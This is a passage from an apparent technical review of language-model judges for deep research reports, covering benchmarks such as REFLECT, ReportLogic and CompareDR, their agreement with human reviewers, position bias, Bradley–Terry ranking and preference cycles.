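Fine-grained and holistic judging also miss different faults. Judges that scored single passages or steps were better at catching repeated searches, missing evidence, poor wording and incomplete coverage. Judges that read the whole text were better at catching passages that drift from the question, and notes that summarize the results so far without identifying what is still missing. According to the paper's introduction, however, fine-grained judging is especially good at catching faults that span several stages of the research, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

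### Rubrics, written reasoning and direct comparison

A rubric helped all four judges in the table when they scored final reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, rising from 23.2% to 56.9% on single passages. A rubric made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 on single steps of work records, and it lowered Qwen3-32B's result from 34.3% to 21.4%. The researchers suggest that weak judges struggle to follow a long record while keeping several ratings separate.

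A rubric replaces one whole-number score with an average of several ratings, so some of the gain on reports may come from breaking ties, as in Chen and colleagues' results on long documents. Breaking ties can't explain all of the gain, though, because averaging several ratings brought no such gain on single steps.

Asking judges to write a short analysis before scoring made rubrics more useful to the stronger ones on final reports, but the results were mixed on work records.

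The researchers also had judges compare the two versions directly, in both orders. The most accurate configurations combined direct comparison with a written analysis and were among the most expensive. This result appears only in a comparison of costs, without a breakdown by type of fault, so it is weak evidence of how much direct comparison helps.

Direct comparison also gives the judge an advantage it wouldn't have with ordinary reports. When two texts are identical except for one passage, the difference shows the judge where to look, whereas reports from different systems differ almost everywhere.

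### Choosing the best of several reports

In best-of-N selection, the judge has to pick the best of several drafts. To imitate this, REFLECT grouped each original with four to seven faulty copies. A judge succeeded only if it scored the original higher than every copy. Judges succeeded less often than on single pairs, particularly for work records.

Some drop was inevitable, because the original has to win every comparison in its group. The success rate for groups therefore can't exceed the average success rate for the pairs in them. For example, if a judge gives 85 to the original and to three of five faulty copies, and 80 to the other two, it succeeds on two of the five pairs, or 40%, but fails on the group. Its scores are still of some use, because a random choice among the four texts with 85 would pick the original 25% of the time, compared with 17% for a random choice among all six.

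Success rates also don't show how much quality is lost when a judge chooses wrongly. In REFLECT, a wrong choice means accepting one planted fault, while real drafts can differ in many ways. Landesberg measured the loss for short answers by having GPT-5 score four candidates for each of 5,000 prompts. The candidate with the highest score was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Choosing by score achieved only 21.0% of the possible gain in quality over a random choice.

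GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the higher figure came from agreement about which prompts had better answers overall. Developers who want to use a judge to choose between drafts should therefore test it on drafts of the same report, since a judge with a good correlation across many questions could still be weak at comparing answers to the same one.

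### Faults that only the sources reveal

A judge can't find some faults by reading the report alone. One REFLECT edit swaps two citation numbers, so each claim cites the other's source. To notice this, the judge has to know what the sources contain. Even in work records, GPT-5.4 succeeded on only 20 of the 54 pairs in which a claim lacked support in the cited or retrieved material, compared with 10 of the 11 in which the system chose the wrong tool.

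*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tests how much access to sources matters, using LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims to check against documents. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 0.5. Giving the judge the documents mattered more for this task than choosing a better judge, since the worst judge with them scored 0.775 and the best judge without them scored 0.587.

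A judge can also rely too heavily on the material it receives. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges checked whether cited documents were still in force and could consult a record of the documents' status. When the record had gaps, they caught fewer outdated citations. Warning them that the record was incomplete, or giving it less authority, restored most or all of the lost detections for Gemini and GPT-5.5 but also brought back false alarms. This suggests that the judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts instead of weighing the two case by case. Gemma, the one open-weight judge, caught at most 5 of the 24 faults hidden by the gaps, however the record was presented.

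False alarms matter because a judge that objects to everything will find every fault. REFLECT guards against this by comparing each faulty text with its original, but it doesn't show how often a judge would wrongly object to a sound report. *trajectory-judge* (2026) measures false alarms, but in records of tool use. It includes faultless records, so any fault a judge reports in them is a false alarm.

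### Three levels of logical quality

ReportLogic sets factual accuracy aside and asks whether a reader can follow and check the argument. Zhao and colleagues divide this into eight dimensions on three levels:

- *Macro-logic* is about the report as a whole: whether it answers the question with a clear position, gives each section a role in the argument, and stays consistent.
- *Expositional logic* is about how easily a reader can follow the text: whether it introduces concepts before using them and connects neighboring passages.
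- *Structural logic* is about support for the conclusions: whether the report offers enough relevant evidence, explains why that evidence supports its claims, and acknowledges limits and objections.

A judge can find some contradictions only by adding up figures from several passages of a report. For example, a report on social classes in China assigns 1%, 10% and 45% of households to three groups, about 80 million households (25% by the report's own figures) to another, and about 25% to the lowest groups. Each number looks plausible, but they add up to 106% before the top group is counted.

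An argument can also lack a step without containing a contradiction. A market report on machines that break open cells for laboratory work attributes rising demand to growth in the biomedical industry, but doesn't explain which laboratory tasks are growing or why they require more of these machines. Zhao and colleagues call a step that connects evidence to a conclusion a *warrant*, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin.

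The human labels cover 1,572 pairs of reports on 262 questions. The questions come from existing research benchmarks and the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora. Four language models wrote the reports from retrieved documents. They were told to write at least 3,000 words in English or 6,000 characters in Chinese. For each pair, Claude 4.5 Sonnet read both reports and wrote a rubric with a question for each dimension, good and bad examples, and hints on where to look. Three annotators then compared the reports, and the majority verdict became the label.

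In a separate test on 200 pairs, Zhao and colleagues measured how much rubrics helped people agree.

| What the annotators received | Agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 70.1% | 0.37 |
| General definitions of the eight dimensions | 78.7% | 0.67 |
| A rubric written for the pair | 81.7% | 0.71 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement like Cohen's kappa, but works with more than two annotators. Here it exaggerates the improvement because the calculated chance level fell from about 53% without a rubric to 37% with a rubric written for the pair. The annotators must have used the three possible verdicts in different proportions with and without a rubric, probably calling more ties when they had one. Raw agreement still rose substantially, from 70.1% to 81.7%.

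People agreed least about internal consistency, where kappa was 0.42 even with a rubric written for the pair. On the other dimensions, it ranged from 0.68 to 0.78. Wang and colleagues' judges also had their lowest agreement with people on consistency. Contradictions between distant passages seem difficult for both people and judges.

### LogicJudge and the general judges

Zhao and colleagues trained LogicJudge from a small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. To build the training data, they had three larger models, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare pairs of reports. They kept the roughly 30,000 pairs on which all three models agreed and the preference stayed the same when they swapped the order of the reports. They first trained LogicJudge to imitate the larger models' explanations and verdicts, then rewarded it for correct verdicts in a valid format. LogicJudge gives a verdict on each of the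 eight dimensions before choosing the better report.

In the test, every judge received the rubric for the pair, and a verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label in both orders of presentation.

| Judge | Research benchmarks (102 pairs) | Zhihu (1,170 pairs) | Quora (300 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicJudge | 74.5% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Majority of its three teachers | 66.7% | 73.6% | 71.3% |
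| Qwen3-Max | 73.5% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 | 62.8% | 71.6% | 70.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.6% | 70.8% | 34.0% |

These results are far better than chance. A judge that picked one of the three possible verdicts at random each time would be right in both orders on only 11% of pairs.

LogicJudge did best on all three sets, but its lead was small. On the research benchmarks, it was right on 76 pairs and Qwen3-Max on 75. Over all 1,572 pairs, it was right on 74.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 72.9%. The more useful result is that LogicJudge, a small model anyone can run, matched its much larger teachers.

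Zhao and colleagues attribute large drops, such as GPT-4.1's on Quora, to differences in writing style. The scoring rule could also produce such drops if a judge started to favor one position, because the judge would then fail on many pairs even if it was often right in one of the two orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar drop on Zhihu, from 74.0% to 41.9%, when it used extended reasoning.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet's role in writing the rubrics complicates all these comparisons. It read both reports before writing the questions and hints given to people and model judges, which may have pushed both groups towards the same answer. Zhao and colleagues found that judges agreed with the human labels more when they had these rubrics, but part of that gain may come from the shared instructions. Annotators checked that the rubrics were usable, though a usable rubric can still draw attention to one report's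 strengths.

### What misleads judges of logic

Zhao and colleagues tested whether judges respond to the argument or its appearance by having Gemini 2.5 Pro alter a sample of 300 reports, and two annotators checked the altered copies. Some copies contained a fault in one dimension. In one, a cautious forecast that a technology could change finance became a prediction that the change was inevitable. A judge failed this test if it preferred the faulty copy on that dimension or called a tie.

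DeepSeek-V3 did worst, with high failure rates on nearly every dimension. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max did much better. The reasoning model o3 often overlooked missing warrants and broken connections between passages. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it supplied the missing steps itself, which would mean that an ability that helps a model solve problems can also make it too lenient as a judge.

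Judges also differed in how well they located a fault. When o3 detected one, it usually lowered its rating only on the affected dimension. Qwen3-Max often lowered its other ratings too, so its ratings on single dimensions are a poor guide to what needs fixing.

The remaining copies kept the argument but changed its appearance. Padding with repeated points misled judges most consistently. Adding headings and numbering, or labeling existing statements as "evidence", also misled some judges. Adding cautious wording had the least effect. Most of these changes had little effect on LogicJudge, but length still influenced it. It also had difficulty with faults in the connections between passages.

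Some of these preferences may be reasonable. Zhao and colleagues define logical quality by how easily a reader can trace and check an argument. Headings can help with that, and so can another of their changes, marking existing causal links with words such as "because" and "therefore". A preference for padding, or for calling a statement evidence when nothing new supports it, is harder to defend.

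### Noticing a flaw and giving it enough weight

A judge may give a flawed report too high a score because it missed the flaw, or because it detected the flaw but gave it little weight. Neither REFLECT nor ReportLogic separates these explanations well. Ebadian and colleagues provide better evidence in their tests of experiment designs, because they also examined the judges' reasoning.

Confounded comparisons are the most common of the eight types of flaw, found in 20.5% of pairs. For example, if a study runs battery buses on flat routes and diesel buses on hilly ones, any difference in energy costs might come from the hills. Judges often named the planted flaw and then excused it. They treated a design as more rigorous because it described the faulty step in detail, or as sound because the faulty step was common practice. Sometimes they repeated the justification given in the design.

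On 896 of the harder pairs of designs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more accurate when told that one design contained a flaw, and more accurate still when told the type of flaw. Separate reviews of the two designs, with criticisms sorted by severity, also helped. Unlike the other hints, these reviews don't require knowing in advance that a flaw exists, so they could also be useful for ordinary reports.

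Some apparent errors by the judges may be reasonable disagreements. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark's pairs are valid, based on reviews of 210 pairs by people with graduate training in machine learning. The reviewers saw 79 pairs that three strong judges had all failed, and called 27 of them ambiguous or invalid. They often agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it made the experiment clearly worse. If a third of Claude Opus 5's failures were on such pairs, it would have judged about 83% of the valid pairs correctly in both orders, compared with 77.9% of all pairs.

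Experiment designs of about 1,000 words are much easier to compare than full reports. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tests automatic reviewers on texts closer to the length of a report, using nearly 150 full papers with faults planted in their research logic. The reviewers failed to detect the faults, which they had to find without a sound version for comparison.

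Judges of deep reasoning in research reports face both difficulties, because two reports on the same question usually have different faults, and the judge has to find them in thousands of words and decide which ones undermine the conclusions. ReportLogic comes closest to this situation because its pairs are different reports, and the best judges did fairly well on them. But its annotators had backgrounds in fields such as linguistics, philosophy and technical writing, and they did not check the facts. An expert in the subject might reject the premise of a report that the annotators considered well argued.

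## Comparing reports passage by passage

Wu and colleagues designed CompareDR to match the relevant passages in two reports before a judge compares them. The full method agreed with a human reviewer on 69 of 80 pairs (86.25%), one of the best results so far for pairwise comparison of full reports. But the same model agreed on 67 pairs when it just read both reports and picked the better one.

### From fixed criteria to matched passages

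CompareDR's 40 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, come from DeepResearch Bench, its successor, and ResearchRubrics, a benchmark with criteria written by experts. Language models drafted criteria for each question, mostly from the source benchmarks' criteria, and three people reviewed the drafts. Wu and colleagues finalized the 1,099 criteria before judging any reports. The judge scores each report separately on 776 of them and uses the other 323 to compare reports in pairs.

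| Quality | Criteria scored separately | Criteria compared in pairs | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (doing what the question asks) | 669 | 0 | 30% |
| Evidence | 106 | 38 | 30% |
| Reasoning | 0 | 98 | 10% |
| Synthesis (combining findings into an answer) | 0 | 67 | 10% |
| Readability | 1 | 120 | 20% |

As in LiveResearchBench, the judge checks coverage one report at a time but assesses analysis by comparison.

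Suppose a pairwise criterion asks which report on the buses gives the council a better basis for its decision. CompareDR would proceed as follows:

1. *Map both reports.* A model lists the claims in each report, with the passages they come from and any conditions. It also records which claims support, limit or rebut others. In report A, the energy and repair costs support the €4 million saving, which supports replacing all thirty buses.
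2. *Find the passages.* The model selects the claims in both maps that bear on the criterion, and a program retrieves the full passages. If a map seems to have a gap, the model can ask for a whole section of the report.
3. *Describe the differences.* The model writes up to three differences between the reports, citing passages from both, without naming a winner. One might be that report A calculates a total saving but ignores winter, while report B covers winter but has no total cost.
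4. *Check sources if necessary.* If the comparison depends on a doubtful factual claim, a second model reads the pages cited for it and searches for others if they don't settle the matter.
5. *Compare in both orders.* The judge receives the differences, the passages, the results of any checks and the full reports. It picks a winner or a tie, then does so again with the reports swapped.

For readability, the judge skips the first four steps and compares the full reports directly.

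PORTIA, an earlier system introduced in *Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), matched passages more simply and worked on short answers. It cut two answers into the same number of pieces and put the corresponding pieces next to each other in the prompt. The pieces were first about equal in length. If the verdict still changed with the order of the answers, PORTIA moved the cuts so that paired pieces shared more words. With PORTIA, GPT-4's consistency when naming the better answer rose from 93.4% to 97.0%, and GPT-3.5's from 78.1% to 88.6%.

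Some of this gain comes from trying twice, since a judge that guessed would give consistent verdicts half the time with one attempt and three quarters of the time with a second. PORTIA also keeps the pieces of each answer in their original order, so it could not match a passage on repair costs in report A's second chapter with one in report B's last chapter. CompareDR can match them because it searches by meaning.

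### The Bradley–Terry model

Nine reports on one question make 36 pairs. To turn the verdicts on these pairs into scores, CompareDR uses an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each report $i$ a strength $\gamma_i$. The probability that report $i$ beats report $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j} = s(u_i - u_j), \qquad u_i = \log \gamma_i$$

where $s$ is the logistic function from the model of position bias. Suppose report X beats Y in six of nine comparisons, Y beats Z in six of nine, and no one compares X with Z. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, and the model predicts that X would beat Z with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 80%.

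The basic model has no ties. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as both a win and a loss, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) explains, but that still treats slight and clear preferences alike. CompareDR instead uses a model from Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, which takes account of both ties and the strength of a preference. In its cumulative form, the probability that report $i$ gets a verdict of level $k$ or better is

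$$P(\text{verdict} \geq k) = s(u_i - u_j - c_k)$$

The cutoffs $c_k$ separate the verdicts. Suppose report $i$ leads by 1, and the cutoffs are 2 for "clearly better", 0.5 for "slightly better", −0.5 for a tie and −2 for "slightly worse".

| Verdict for report $i$ | Points | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly better | 100 | 26.9% |
| Slightly better | 75 | 35.4% |
| Tie | 50 | 19.5% |
| Slightly worse | 25 | 13.5% |
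| Clearly worse | 0 | 4.7% |

The report's expected score from this comparison is about 67 points. Its pairwise score is the average of its expected scores against all the other reports on the question, so it depends on which systems are in the ranking. Adding a strong system would lower the others' scores even though their reports stayed the same.

The model also explains why some wrong verdicts harm a ranking more than others. *Pair Difficulty Matters* points out that two close reports are almost equally likely to win, so a flipped verdict between them changes little. With a gap in strength of 0.1, the stronger report is only 1.1 times as likely to win as the weaker one. With a gap of 3, it is 20 times as likely to win, so a flipped verdict is strong evidence of a faulty judge.

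In a test on school reading texts, the small model Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. But the rankings from their verdicts correlated about equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69.

### Preference cycles

A judge may prefer report X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If the preferred report in each pair wins two thirds of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three reports the same strength and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each report in every comparison. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model has too few parameters to represent such a cycle. Nine reports form 36 pairs, each with its own win probability, but the model has only eight free strengths.

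Cycles matter most when a benchmark compares every system with a single opponent, because the ranking can change with the opponent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found this with chatbot answers. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 4.0% of questions when the three chatbots were far apart in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% in every case, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Comparing all systems with each other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964.

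CompareDR's judge, GPT-5.5, produced cycles in 34 of 11,305 groups of three reports, or 0.30%. Other studies found higher rates with older judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long-form answers, found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. It left out some groups that could not have formed a cycle, which raises its rates.

A low overall rate of cycles can hide problems on particular questions. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare the coherence of news summaries. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of groups were cycles, but between a third and a half of the articles had at least one. In CompareDR, 34 cycles can affect at most 34 of the 323 pairwise criteria, or about one in ten.

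Part of CompareDR's advantage comes from averaging the verdicts in both orders before looking for cycles, which turns some contradictory verdicts into ties. But leaving out groups with ties raises the cycle rate only to 0.36%. A low rate doesn't prove that a judge is accurate, since a judge that always preferred the longer report would never produce a cycle.

### Agreement on 80 pairs

To test the method, one member of the project team compared 80 pairs of reports from seven systems, two pairs for each question. The reviewer did not see the systems' names or the judge's verdicts. Wu and colleagues then compared four automatic methods with the reviewer's choices.

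| Method | Agreement | Matches on the 73 pairs with a human winner | Matches on the 7 human ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CompareDR | 86.25% | 69 | 0 |
| Direct comparison | 83.75% | 67 | 0 |
| OpenRS | 78.75% | 62 | 1 |
| Source benchmarks' own methods | 63.75% | 48 | 3 |

The published agreement, kappa and F1 figures imply the counts in the last two columns for the lower three methods.

For direct comparison, GPT-5.5 read both reports and chose the better one, using only general definitions of the five qualities. CompareDR's lead over this approach is 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.75 to 8.75, so the test does not show that the full method is better. Its lead over the source benchmarks' methods is much larger, but those methods include RACE and checklists, and some used different judges, so pairwise comparison alone does not explain the gap.

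OpenRS takes the opposite approach to CompareDR's fixed criteria. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have a model list the differences between two answers, then write weighted criteria for that pair. The judge gives each criterion a verdict $v_k$ from −2 to 2, and the overall preference is the weighted average:

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

For example, the judge might find report A slightly better on total cost (weight 2), much worse on winter range (weight 3) and slightly worse on charging (weight 1). The weighted average is (2 − 6 − 1)/6 = −0.83, so report B wins. If the verdicts from the two orders contradict each other, OpenRS records a tie.

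On RewardBench 2, a test with short answers, OpenRS scored 90.7%. It scored 88.9% without first listing the answers' differences, and 86.2% when the model wrote the criteria from the question alone. Looking at how two answers differ therefore seems to help. But a model that has already read both answers may write criteria to justify its first impression. Fixed criteria prevent this, but CompareDR's lead over OpenRS on reports is uncertain, with an interval from −2.50 to 16.25 points.

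CompareDR calls a tie only when two reports' total scores are less than one point apart, and it picked a winner in all 80 pairs. A council choosing between two equally useful reports would still get a recommendation for one of them, with no sign that the other was just as useful.

### One reviewer and some easy pairs

When the reviewer named a winner, CompareDR agreed 95% of the time. Experts in other studies usually agree with each other much less often. The pairs may have been unusually easy, or the reviewer and CompareDR may have applied the same criteria, since the reviewer belonged to the project team and used its definitions of the five qualities. With only one reviewer, the study also could not measure how often two people would agree on these pairs.

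Wu and colleagues chose pairs with small, medium and large gaps in the judge's scores. The systems' scores range from 38.89 to 84.12 points, and 18 of the 21 possible pairs of systems are more than ten points apart on average. A method could agree with the reviewer on 98% of the easiest third of the pairs, 90% of the middle third and 71% of the closest third, and still reach 86% overall. Overall agreement is therefore a poor guide to how well CompareDR would do on two good reports of similar quality.

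The sample is also small, at 80 pairs, and the 95% interval around 86.25% runs from 77.50% to 93.75%. That interval treats the weights of the five qualities as fixed. If the researchers looked at these pairs when choosing the weights, the real uncertainty is greater.

### Agreement on each quality

Agreement was lower on every individual quality than the 86.25% overall: 78.75% for reasoning, 72.50% for synthesis, 67.50% for readability, 65.00% for responsiveness and 58.75% for evidence. Responsiveness and evidence, which had the lowest agreement, together make up 60% of the score. Some of these disagreements presumably cancel out in the total, and the reviewer may have called more ties on single qualities. Even so, the overall figure is not a reliable guide to agreement on which report has better evidence.

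The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the method:

| Version | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Full CompareDR | 86.25% |
| Without source checks | 86.25% |
| Summaries instead of maps, and no source checks in comparing content | 83.75% |
| Pairwise criteria only | 82.50% |
| Separately scored criteria only | 77.50% |

None of these tests removes only passage matching, since the version with summaries still matches passages. Direct comparison comes closest. It removes passage matching along with the maps, the fixed criteria and the separate scores, and it lost only two pairs. Pairwise criteria alone did slightly worse than direct comparison, probably because they leave out responsiveness.

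### What the source checks changed

The source checks did not change overall agreement, but they changed some individual scores. In a report on removing alcohol from wine, Gemini described a machine called a spinning cone column and cited a study for its operating temperatures, but the study was about a different technology with no moving parts. After the check, the judge lowered Gemini's score on one evidence criterion from 4 to 3, and a competing report's advantage on a related criterion went from slight to clear.

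In another case, the question asked for research from before May 2024, and the report cited a study dated only "2024". The check showed that the study came out in September, and the score fell from 4 to 3. In a third case, the check confirmed a claim about a monitoring program's memory use, and the score rose from 4 to 5.

Such corrections might not affect agreement for several reasons. A question has 27.5 criteria on average, so changing the score on one of them by one point rarely reverses the overall result. The checks also made mistakes, such as lowering a score because a source would not open. And if the reviewer did not open the sources, a judge that correctly identified a bad citation could end up further from the reviewer's verdict.

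### Improved and worsened reports

In a second test, Wu and colleagues took one report for each question and made three new versions: one better, one worse and one equally good. People agreed on the changes, an AI coding system made them, and people then confirmed the results. The rewrites mainly changed the analysis, synthesis, qualifications and presentation, and kept the facts and topics. The researchers compared four scoring methods on 119 of the 120 versions, because one method failed to score the other version.

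| Method | Better versions recognized | Worse versions recognized | Equal versions recognized | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CompareDR | 80.0% | 47.5% | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| Same criteria, all scored separately | 15.0% | 35.0% | 74.4% | 41.2% |
| RACE | 30.0% | 50.0% | 43.6% | 41.2% |
| Source benchmarks' own methods | 52.5% | 40.0% | 15.4% | 36.1% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time. CompareDR was clearly the best method overall, but it recognized only 19 of the 40 worse versions, one fewer than RACE. Perhaps a language model makes a text smoother when it rewrites it, so even a version with weaker analysis reads well.

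These figures are probably too high for all four methods. Each method counts two scores as equal if they are within a set margin of each other, and the researchers chose the margin that worked best on these same reports. For CompareDR it was 1.70 points. The judge was a DeepSeek model, not GPT-5.5, so these results can't be combined with those on the 80 pairs.

CompareDR recognized 70 of the 123 changes in quality that the revisions were meant to make, while scoring each report separately with the same criteria recognized 50. Readability accounts for 15 of the 20 extra correct answers, as CompareDR recognized 21 of 25 readability changes and separate scoring recognized 6. But the judge assesses readability from the full reports, without matched passages. On all the other qualities together, CompareDR recognized 49 of 98 changes and separate scoring 44. The test is therefore good evidence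 that comparing reports directly helps, but weak evidence that matching their passages does.

### Order and repetition

The order tests are more encouraging for passage matching. Across 6,783 comparisons on single criteria, GPT-5.5 gave verdicts in the same direction in both orders 91.1% of the time. It reversed the winner in 6.5% of cases and switched between a winner and a tie in 2.4%. In a smaller test on ten questions, all three judges were more consistent when they compared matched passages than when they compared readability from the full reports.

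| Judge | Same direction, matched passages | Same direction, readability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.1% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 63.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its readability winner 20 times when the order of the reports was swapped, each time picking whichever report came first. Matched passages may reduce this bias by showing the judge the same differences in either order. But readability may also be harder to judge consistently, so a fair test would compare the same criteria with and without matched passages.

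Some of the changes after a swap are not caused by the order. When GPT-5.5 repeated the comparisons without a swap, 5.6% of its verdicts changed direction, compared with 10.6% after a swap. All these tests reused the same maps, differences and source checks. If a model rebuilt them, it might choose other passages, and the verdicts would probably vary more.

### Token cost

CompareDR's evaluation used 688 million recorded tokens, or about 478,000 for each of the 1,440 pairs of reports. If the reports averaged 10,000 tokens, reading both in both orders would take about 40,000 tokens per pair. The recorded total also includes separate scores, source checks and explanations tied to passages, which a developer may want even if they don't change which report wins. It excludes 1,422 requests whose token use wasn't recorded.

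Because the Bradley–Terry model can use indirect comparisons, developers can add a system to a ranking without comparing it with every other one. In a simulation with seven systems, Wu and colleagues compared a new system with two of the other six on each question. This cut the tokens needed to add it by an estimated 64%, and its total score differed from its score in the full comparison by 0.32 points on average. The new system got the same rank as in the full comparison 93% of the time overall, but only 74% to 78% of the time when it was one of two systems with nearly equal scores.

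### LongCat's place in the ranking

The CompareDR and LongCat teams share an employer, and Wanli Wu, He Zhu, Yue Xu and Haolin Ren are the first four people named on both CompareDR and *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*. Members of the project team reviewed the criteria and compared the 80 pairs.

The LongCat reports in the final ranking are also different from those in the human test. LongCat's overall score rose from 68.77 in the seven-system set used for that test to 82.62 in the nine-system ranking, and its readability score rose from 32.99 to 66.61. Adding two systems to the comparison can't explain the increase, because LongCat's responsiveness score also rose, and that score doesn't depend on the other systems. Five of the other six systems kept the same responsiveness score. The new LongCat reports probably came from an improved version of the system. If its developers used CompareDR's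 results to improve it, part of the gain may come from fitting the benchmark.

The choice of questions may have helped too. LongCat's developers tested their designs on parts of DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics, which supply 34 of CompareDR's 40 questions, so they may have used some of the same questions.

The results show no sign that the judging itself favored LongCat, which came second to ChatGPT Deep Research in CompareDR but first in its developers' own tests on all three source benchmarks. The judge, GPT-5.5, comes from OpenAI, which could have helped ChatGPT, but GPT Researcher, an open-source system that also runs on GPT-5.5, came only sixth. When other models judged four of the systems on 20 of the questions, a DeepSeek model produced the same ranking as GPT-5.5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro put LongCat above ChatGPT. In the full comparison, ChatGPT and LongCat were 0.46 points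 apart, too small a gap to say which one writes better reports.
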